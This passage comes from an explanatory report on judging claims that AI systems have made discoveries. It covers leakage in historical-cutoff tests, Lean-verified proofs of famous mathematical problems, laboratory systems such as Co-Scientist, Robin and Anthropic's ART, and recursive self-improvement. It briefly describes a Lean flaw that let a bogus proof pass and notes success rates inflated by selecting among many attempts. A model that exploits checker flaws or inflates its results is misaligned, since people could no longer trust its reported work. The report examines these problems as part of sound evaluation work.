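| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | Not tested | 52% |

Luo and colleagues didn't test TypewriterLM on discovery, and there seems to be no convincing report of any of these models reaching a major later breakthrough. This isn't surprising, since most of them do little better than guessing on school science questions.

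Too little old text survives in digital form. TypewriterLM's collection has 54 billion tokens (pieces of words), and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) puts Talkie's at 260 billion, whereas developers train modern models on trillions. The text is also not ideal for teaching a model physics. About 98% of TypewriterLM's collection comes from Harvard's library books and only 0.13% from its dedicated set of scientific papers. The collection is all in English, although much of the physics and mathematics that Einstein used was in German. If such a model failed, it would therefore show very little about whether language models can make discoveries.

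### Leaks from the future

A success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge gets into old text in many ways. Libraries add modern notes and catalog entries to scanned books. Facts about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM because its filter had let in later volumes of series that began before 1913. Talkie could name who was US president in 1936. Modern AI software for turning scans into text can also insert present-day facts, so Talkie's developers avoided it.

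Leakage can also happen after the main training, when developers teach the model to answer questions. They usually do this with example answers from modern people or modern AI, which can pass on modern concepts along with the format. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this leakage by accepting only answers whose words came from an old source passage, apart from basic words such as "the".

In tests for leaks, no model showed knowledge of more than 1% of events after its cutoff. This doesn't rule out leaks, because a model may fail to recall events that were in its training text. Even one leaked passage could spoil a test, and a 1,000-token encyclopedia article on relativity would make up only one part in 54 million of TypewriterLM's training text.

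### Questions that give away the answer

A cheaper option is to instruct a modern model to ignore anything from after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model its memory ends on that date. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly connected to the question. For example, a model told to act as a physicist in 1911 would still have information about which puzzles turned out to matter.

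*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) rewrites famous discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms, so that a model can't just recite the answer. But the model may still recognize the discovery, and whoever writes the puzzle has already picked out the right problem and the relevant facts.

The wording of a test question can give away the answer even if the training text has no leaks. "What should physicists work on next?" leaves the whole discovery to the model. "How can gravity be made consistent with special relativity?" supplies the problem, and identifying that problem was a large part of Einstein's achievement. "Could gravity be the curvature of space and time?" supplies the answer. Testers can also help after the model has answered, by reading 10,000 attempts and picking the one that resembles general relativity. A fair test would fix the question in advance and require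 the model to choose which answer to submit.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, has suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it shouldn't know about yet. This avoids the shortage of old text, because a current model can take the test. *HindSight* (2026) similarly scores ideas from before a date against papers published after it, as IdeaTaste does. However, developers keep updating their models, so each discovery is usable only for a short time, and few recent papers are on the scale of relativity.

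### What an innovator claim would need

These experiments reasonably support the weaker claim that AI can help people invent. When researchers carried out ideas from a 2024 model and from specialists in the same field, the model's ideas weren't clearly worse. A researcher short of ideas could get something worth trying from such a system, after checking the literature.

Controlled studies of AI research ideas don't establish that AI produces ideas new to human knowledge. Blind review measures how new an idea seems, and carrying it out measures how well it works. A search for earlier sources can prove that an idea is old, but finding none only makes it more likely that the idea is new. A historical cutoff test could show that a system is capable of a great discovery, but people would already have made that discovery. A convincing test would need specialists to try hard to find earlier sources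 for the ideas, as well as a full trial of the same ideas.

Even that could miss an innovator, because averages are a poor measure of rare successes. Suppose one AI idea in 1,000 is excellent. A study that carries out 24 AI ideas, as Si and colleagues did, would have only a 2.4% chance of including an excellent one. Carrying out all 1,000 at 103 hours each would take one person about 50 years of full-time work, and neither human reviewers nor language models are yet good enough at picking the best ideas in advance. Strong evidence is therefore most likely to come from fields where checking an idea takes far less work than having it, such as mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof.

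## Checking claimed discoveries in mathematics

Correctness is unusually easy to establish in mathematics, but it is only one of five things to check about any claimed discovery:

1. Is it correct?
2. Is it new to the field's recorded knowledge?
3. Does it matter to people in the field?
4. What did people contribute, including choosing the problem and picking out the answer?
5. How many attempts did the system make, including attempts at other problems?

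In most sciences, a large number of attempts is a reason to doubt any one success. If researchers test 1,000 useless drugs at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 will seem to work. In mathematics, a valid proof found on the thousandth attempt is as sound as one found on the first, so the number of attempts is mainly evidence of how capable the system is and how much effort each success takes.

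### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof is a proof written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step using a few fixed logical rules. Even if an AI system submits thousands of faulty arguments, the kernel should reject them all.

The largest test so far came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and no person has read all of it. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct using four criteria that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published the week before.

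| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

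Lean has had flaws that a proof could exploit. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. Using several checkers makes this much less likely, because they would all need the same bug.

The bigger remaining risk is that the formal statement isn't the intended one. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Suppose someone writes "by at most 2" in the formal version and forgets to require two different primes. Every prime then forms a pair with itself, and the formal statement follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept a proof of that statement, but the twin prime conjecture would remain unproven.

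For the Riemann hypothesis this risk is very small, because the statement is short and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* notes that Alpöge didn't write it. The risk is harder to rule out in other subjects. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half of another famous problem, that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the formal proof corresponded to the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they published about a million lines of Lean but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they did not fully understand. Outsiders can therefore check the formal result but can't yet study the written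 argument.

A formal proof also doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which is negative at *x* = 0, and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the factors and returned a valid formal proof, which shows that the theorem is true even though the written proof is still wrong.

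### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

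The solutions GPT-5 found were correct but not new. Finding them was still useful, but it meets only the weaker wording of the innovator stage, in which AI aids invention.

Google DeepMind later got a better estimate of how often this happens by running its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Experts were able to grade 200 of the answers that passed the agent's own screening, and they found that 137 were wrong. A developer who counted every technically correct answer would have announced the other 63 as solutions, but 50 of those answered a reading of the question that Erdős can't have intended. Eight of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, so only five results seemed new.

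Later claims have raised the same doubt. In January 2026, OpenAI and the AI company Harmonic said their systems had solved an Erdős problem, but TechSpot reports that some mathematicians thought the result resembled earlier human work. This doubt is most likely to arise with obscure problems, because few people have looked for a solution or would notice one. Specialists would almost certainly know if someone had already solved a famous problem.

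### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that a model had settled a famous problem. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. The grid points (1, 8) and (4, 7) are both √65 from (0, 0), because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. Some numbers are the sum of two squares in a great many ways. If you choose one of them and shrink the grid until its square root becomes one unit, most points have many neighbors at exactly the right distance. The number of pairs then grows like

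$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, *C*/log log *n*, shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that it must shrink for every possible arrangement.

OpenAI's model disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, it constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The conjecture required the extra exponent to shrink toward zero as *n* grows, so even this small fixed value contradicts it, although *n*^0.014 is only about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points.

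The model reached this result by replacing the grid with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, which have more of the symmetries that produce equal distances. This is what Boden calls combinational creativity, since specialists in that field already knew the tools but hadn't expected them to matter for plane geometry.

The result does well on most of the checks. Outside mathematicians verified the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. An overlooked earlier solution is very unlikely, since Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself. Bloom, who had objected strongly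 to the 2025 claim, asked whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better and answered "a moderated yes".

OpenAI gave these mathematicians early access and published their reactions, so they aren't a random sample of the profession. Bloom's opinion carries extra weight because he had publicly contradicted the company before.

People chose the problem and later improved and explained the result, but OpenAI reports that the model produced the proof itself and that nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this question. The record is weakest on the number of attempts, because OpenAI tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" without reporting how many there were or how many attempts failed. OpenAI measured the success rate on this problem at different amounts of computing power only after it knew that a solution existed.

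### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, that its AI agents had proved that the speed can become infinite. In their solution, a vortex gets narrower and faster while its total energy stays finite.

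There is strong evidence that the theorem is correct. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the Lean community had checked the formal proof with programs they had built themselves. The 166-page written proof is less certain. Bastounis and colleagues compared it with the Lean code and found that they don't match. For example, to bound one function, the written proof needs control of four more derivatives than it bounds, while the closest Lean theorem uses a different argument and is weaker because it needs five.

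Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Clay said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled". Under its rules, Clay considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

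How much the result matters depends on which version of the problem it solves. Clay's official statement accepts a proof of any one of four claims, two that smooth flow lasts forever and two that it can break down. The breakdown versions allow an outside force, such as stirring, and OpenAI's solution uses one. The solution therefore meets the official wording but leaves open whether smooth flow can break down without an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed on November 20 to have proved that it can. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they hadn't yet released a data file that others need to check a key step.

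The theorem was new, but mathematicians had already developed important parts of the approach. Quanta Magazine traces the change in expert opinion to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong evidence that the simpler Euler equations could break down. Buckmaster credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the idea of using a smooth outside force, and wrote in a public statement quoted by Live Science that "almost nobody else I know of was working on it". He and Alpöge had used this approach with AI models in August to settle a forced version of the Euler problem.

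Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts that the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was released. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's Codex prompts couldn't have influenced the system. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI holds the records.

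The agents found the proof, but OpenAI's staff repeatedly decided where effort should go. They launched the project after hearing a rumor that others had solved two Millennium problems, which suggested that the effort might succeed. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When the agents solved an unforced Euler problem, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff later used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and passed them on to the others.

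OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents worked in the successful group and that the solution came 88 hours after the first agents started. It also reported that the Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems attempted. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* says OpenAI's researchers estimated the cost in the millions of dollars. The agents started on all six open Millennium problems, but OpenAI moved agents away from the other five partway through, so one in six isn't a fair success rate.

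### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

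These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because it includes only problems found almost immediately. An OpenAI representative said that about half of the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This seems right, because releasing certified theorems together with unchecked ones leaves other people to sort them.

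Buzzard's experience shows that this sorting takes a lot of work and that a total of 722 can mean little. He looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialty, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a formal proof. This is one person's judgment of a small part of the collection, which also includes claims about very prominent problems. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

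OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing data on attempts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but the true success rate could be lower, because some published results may be wrong or only partial, or higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered insignificant. The company didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help they gave the model.

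By the time leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on October 29, many were excited about AI and largely accepted that it could now solve serious problems. But they objected to how developers were releasing the results, citing secrecy, nearly unreadable papers and the amount of checking left to others.

### Grading autonomy and significance

Google DeepMind's *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) proposes a grid that classifies each result with a letter for how the work was divided between humans and AI, and a number for how significant the result is.

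| Autonomy | Significance |
|---|---|
| H: mainly human, with minor help from AI | 0: negligible novelty |
| C: substantial collaboration | 1: minor novelty |
| A: essentially autonomous | 2: publishable research |
| | 3: major advance |
| | 4: landmark breakthrough |

DeepMind rated its own best autonomous result, a calculation in arithmetic geometry, as A2 and claimed no results at level 3 or 4. The unit distance result belongs at A3 because the model found the argument without mathematical hints, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, and the problem was central to its field. Bloom's "moderated yes" is a reason not to rate it at level 4.

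The grid makes it easy to compare very different achievements. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude toward a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, according to a note by Alpöge quoted in the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. That makes the proof C4, more significant than the unit distance result but weaker evidence of what AI can do without an expert.

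Navier–Stokes is harder to place. A reader would choose A based only on who wrote the proof, but C if they also counted the redirection of agents and the sharing of insights. The grid also doesn't record the number of attempts, so an A3 found on the first try looks the same as one found after 10,000 failures.

### Measuring success on a fixed set of problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, a fixed list of 68 problems, is a better guide to the success rate than company announcements. AI solved two of the problems within the fixed budget, or 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%.

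Across all attempts, including those outside the fixed budget, AI solved five problems for a total cost of over $220,000. That is more than $44,000 per solution, including the cost of failed attempts. Calling this a 7.4% success rate and comparing it with the 2.9% would be misleading, because the extra solutions required extra spending.

For the First Proof challenge, 11 mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in February 2026. They had already proved the answers but kept them encrypted for about a week, so no system could find them in the literature. DeepMind reported that Aletheia had answered six of the questions without human help. Most of the experts DeepMind consulted judged these six answers correct, though they disagreed about one. OpenAI at first thought six of its own answers were probably correct, then reduced this to five after finding an error. Its staff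 had sometimes chosen the best of several attempts, so its result was less autonomous than DeepMind's.

Six out of ten is far above 2.9%, but the two tests measure different things. The mathematicians who wrote the First Proof questions had already found a reasonably short answer to each one. Nobody knows whether an open Erdős problem has such an answer. First Proof is better evidence that AI can do the routine parts of a mathematician's research than that it can settle questions people have failed to answer. Its result is also imprecise because it has only ten questions, and the 95% interval for the success rate is about 31% to 83%.

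### Whether this makes AI an innovator in general

After the unit distance result, OpenAI argued that the same abilities would help in biology, physics and medicine, because a model that can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields should be useful anywhere. The result's connection between number theory and geometry partly supports this. The model also had to come up with the construction before anyone could verify it, since checking can only filter ideas that already exist.

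However, cheap checking helps in two ways that other fields can't easily copy. It makes reinforcement learning easier, as it does in coding, and it lets developers discard a model's failures cheaply. Suppose each attempt costs $1,300 and one in 34 succeeds, the rate on the FrontierMath Erdős set. If checking is free, each success costs about $44,000. If each attempt also needs 100 hours of a researcher's time at $100 an hour, each success costs about $384,000. Researchers in Si and colleagues' study spent roughly that long carrying out each idea. In a laboratory, where experiments can also give a wrong answer, the same rate of good ideas might not be worth paying for.

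People also posed the problems in all these cases. Erdős, Riemann and the Clay institute had stated precisely what would count as an answer, and generations of mathematicians had established that the answers were worth having. Solving famous problems is therefore little evidence that AI can identify a question worth asking. The AI's Yang–Mills proof also relied heavily on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s.

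The unit distance result alone justifies saying that AI has produced an important new idea in mathematics, not merely helped a person have one. It supports calling AI an innovator on well-defined problems where someone can check the answer. A developer who claims that AI has reached the innovator stage in general needs separate evidence from fields where plausible ideas can be wrong and can't be tested with a proof checker.

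## Checking claimed discoveries in laboratory science

Claimed discoveries in laboratory science have to be checked by experiment, because no program can verify them the way Lean verifies a proof. When an AI system proposes that a drug kills leukemia cells, someone has to grow the cells, add the drug and count how many die. So far, people have usually done this work, and the count can be misleading. Two of the five checks used for mathematics therefore change. Correctness is much harder to establish, and the number of attempts now affects how much to believe each result.

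Suppose one in ten of a system's hypotheses is true. A laboratory tests 1,000 of them once each, with an experiment that confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. Eighty true hypotheses and 45 false ones pass, so more than a third of the apparent discoveries are wrong. If a second laboratory repeats the experiment on those 125, about 64 true hypotheses and two false ones pass again.

Novelty is also harder to judge, because part of a sensible biological hypothesis is often already published. Earlier papers may mention the drug's target but not the drug, or the enzyme but not the unusual DNA beside it.

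### Why helping with a discovery is a low bar

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, fit OpenAI's description "aid in invention" before ChatGPT existed. Biologists use its predictions to decide, for example, where on a protein a drug might attach. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Anthropic's Jonah Cool calls AlphaFold's achievement incredible but distinguishes it from AI agents that work with research teams throughout a project.

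AI can also help with a discovery by sorting data. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and his team were searching for new molecular systems, but the proteins they found were too varied for standard methods to show how they were related. According to the McGovern Institute, a language model trained on proteins helped the team group them. One group stood out because its genes contained regularly spaced repeats, like part of a CRISPR system. The team named these systems TIGR-Tas.

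A single case in which an AI system really helped a user is enough to show that it aided a discovery. To show that the system originated the discovery, a developer has to rule out every other possible source of the idea, including the wording of the question, the published literature, other researchers' unpublished work and the people who selected the successful idea.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a Google system in which several agents built on the Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticize them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the best. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes its best-known result, which is about cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. Each cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects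 bacteria. Researchers did not know how the same cf-PICIs had reached so many bacterial species.

A group at Imperial College London, including José Penadés and Tiago Costa, had already found, but not published, that the elements can use tails from different phages, which lets them enter different bacteria. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question and, according to Gottweis and colleagues, "only minimal background information". Within two days it ranked the same explanation first.

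This was a good test in that the system couldn't have copied the finished result from a paper, and the laboratory had experimental evidence to compare its answer with. But the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these elements take only the tails of phages, which is most of the answer. Penadés told New Scientist in 2025 that the system had put together pieces that had all been published separately, which is an example of what Boden called combinational creativity. Comparing the system's two days with the laboratory's years is misleading, because the laboratory also had to find the question and do the experiments.

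Google presents Co-Scientist as a collaborator that needs a scientist's involvement, and the paper accurately says that the system "recapitulated" the finding. One figure caption overstates the results by saying that laboratory experiments later verified all of the system's hypotheses. The Imperial group had made its discovery before it asked Co-Scientist the question, and some of the drugs in the paper didn't work.

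The experiments on those drugs tested new predictions. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might treat cancer, and oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukemia. Three of the five inhibited leukemia cells. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit when given alone to relapsed patients in a trial, so Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease.

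The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts selected three, and only KIRA6 had much effect. The table shows the dose that halved cell survival or growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 dose (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukemia | 144 |
| HL-60, leukemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukemia | 1,750 |
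| TK6, not leukemia | 180 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the comparison cells. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 needed about five and ten times the dose that harmed the comparison cells, so the drug would not work against them at a safe dose. They suggest that KIRA6 may work best on leukemias that resemble stem cells, as KG-1a does. That may be right, but it needs a separate experiment, because the data that prompted this explanation can't also confirm it. Co-Scientist rated the idea only moderately novel, since others had tried to treat this leukemia by aiming different drugs at the same target.

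### FutureHouse's Robin

Robin, built by the research organization FutureHouse, does more of the work between experiments. According to Clinical Laboratory International, *Nature* published the Robin study by Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues on May 19, 2026. Two of Robin's agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, interprets laboratory data and proposes follow-up experiments.

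The researchers applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells at the back of the eye normally swallows debris shed by the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for a drug that would make this layer swallow more, and chose ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil had this effect in cultured cells. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity, and its analysis pointed to ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.

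FutureHouse says that Robin produced the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses, while people did the laboratory work. If so, Robin did more of the reasoning than Co-Scientist did in the leukemia study, where oncologists chose what to test. In a commentary on both systems, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine saw a shift toward "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". People could still choose the disease and handle the cells in such a cycle.

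FutureHouse made a narrow claim of novelty, that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease. Ripasudil blocks an enzyme called ROCK, and eye researchers had already used other ROCK inhibitors to help this type of cell grow in culture. So although the pairing of drug and disease could be new, the idea that ROCK inhibitors benefit these cells was not, and anyone who knew the earlier work had a reason to try ripasudil.

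The experiments also can't show that ripasudil treats the disease. The drug made cells in a dish swallow more debris, which is a reason to run further studies, but only a clinical trial could show that it helps patients keep more of their sight.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a system in viruses, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching a database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

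In one of the 20, an agent reading the raw DNA beside a known type of enzyme noticed a regular series of repeats. The enzyme, the repeats, and a neighboring gene for a protein of unknown function make up a system that Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

How much of this was Claude's idea depends partly on its instructions. Zimmer's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that Anthropic's scientists supplied five example enzymes but did not disclose their exact prompts. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that the instructions told the agents to look for undescribed partner genes next to the enzyme but did not mention repeats. The repeats are therefore better evidence of Claude's own judgment than the partner gene, which is the kind of thing the agents were told to find.

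Nobody knows what ART does. Data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers show that an infected bacterium makes large amounts of RNA from the repeats, and Anthropic's scientists also got short RNAs from the repeats in *E. coli*. But Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* notes that the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or uses these RNAs. ART's resemblance to CRISPR is also limited, since it has none of the *cas* genes that make CRISPR's cutting proteins and the gaps between its repeats are several times longer.

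Anthropic acknowledged that the enzyme was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper that had described such an enzyme, and the non-coding DNA next to it, in one of these viruses. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognize the repeats and the partner protein.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. He told Zimmer that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that he and his colleagues had studied them for four years. He said they had recognized the repeats more than a year before the announcement and had analyzed the same 2022 data. They had not published any of this, but they had shared drafts and key findings with Claude while using it for their research.

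Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists could not see those transcripts. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre has not accused the company of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the word "autonomous" implies.

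There is decent evidence that Mestre's group recognized the repeats first. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting the group's work, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others had known about these systems for years. If the group was first, ART fails Boden's test for historical creativity. It could still be new to the field's recorded knowledge, because Mestre hadn't published.

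The evidence that Claude used Mestre's findings is much weaker. Mestre doubts that agents could have found the systems so quickly unaided, since they are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random DNA. But *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's own preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites session transcripts in which Claude recognizes the repeats by reading the DNA. It also identifies signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This makes an independent discovery plausible, but a transcript can't show what a model learned in training.

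### Who did each step

| | Co-Scientist: gene transfer | Co-Scientist: leukemia drugs | Robin | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the question | Imperial group, which knew the answer | Researchers | Researchers | Anthropic's scientists |
| Proposed the idea | Co-Scientist, from partly published work | Co-Scientist | Robin | Claude; Mestre says his group had it earlier |
| Chose among candidates | Co-Scientist | Co-Scientist ranked them; experts made the final choice | Robin | Claude cut the list to 20; people assessed the reports |
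| Designed the test | Imperial group | Researchers, partly following Co-Scientist's reasoning | Robin | Anthropic's scientists |
| Ran the test | Imperial group | People | People | People |
| Interpreted the result | Imperial group | Researchers | Robin, by FutureHouse's account | Mainly Anthropic's scientists |

In the leukemia study, the success rate of three out of five reflects the work of both Co-Scientist and the oncologists who chose which candidates to test, since nobody tested the other 25. People may also have contributed expertise to ART in less visible ways. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". According to Recul, he also observed that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

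### What would establish that an AI originated a result

The developer should register the prediction before anyone does the experiment. A dated deposit would state the hypothesis, the planned test, the result that would count as failure and the number of rival hypotheses. If Co-Scientist had predicted that KIRA6 would affect KG-1a cells at a tenth of the dose that harms the comparison cells, the result would have been much more impressive. Anthropic can still register a prediction about ART, because ART's function is unknown. Claude could predict now whether the enzyme copies the RNAs from the repeats and specify what result would prove the prediction wrong. Researchers in Mestre's position could also protect themselves by depositing a dated, encrypted copy of a finding before sharing it with an AI company.

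A laboratory with no stake in the result should then repeat the experiment. Anthropic came closer to this standard in its work on binders, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* includes the initial prompt and reports success rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the target. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, though The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic reported the results itself. This is good evidence that Claude can design proteins, although people chose the targets.

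Finally, outsiders need a full record of what the system was told. For ART, that means the exact prompts, the five examples, every message from a person and all 20 reports, including the 19 that Anthropic didn't announce. An independent auditor would also have to search the training data for Mestre's drafts.

Anthropic could run an easier, partial check by showing the same DNA to a model it finished training before Mestre's group found the repeats. If the older model also detected the repeats, Claude wouldn't have needed Mestre's work to recognize them. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because the older model might be worse at reading DNA.

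## Judging how far AI can do AI research

Unlike laboratory biology, AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI system could in principle do every step, from choosing a question to running the experiment. The work requires the abilities of both the agent and innovator stages, because a project can take months and its result has to be new. Developers track AI's ability to do AI research more closely than any other milestone because a model that is good at it can help build a better model, which could speed up later progress.

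People call this prospect recursive self-improvement, but they use the term inconsistently, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. By the loosest definition, a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, which almost every technology does. A strict definition, which Anthropic used in June 2026, requires the technology to have fully automated its own improvement.

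Company announcements about AI's role in AI research can mean that AI does more of the work, that research goes faster, or that AI supplies the ideas. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. AI could write all of a company's code without speeding up its research, if the researchers were mostly waiting for computing time. Research could also go twice as fast while people still came up with all the ideas.

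### The automated research intern

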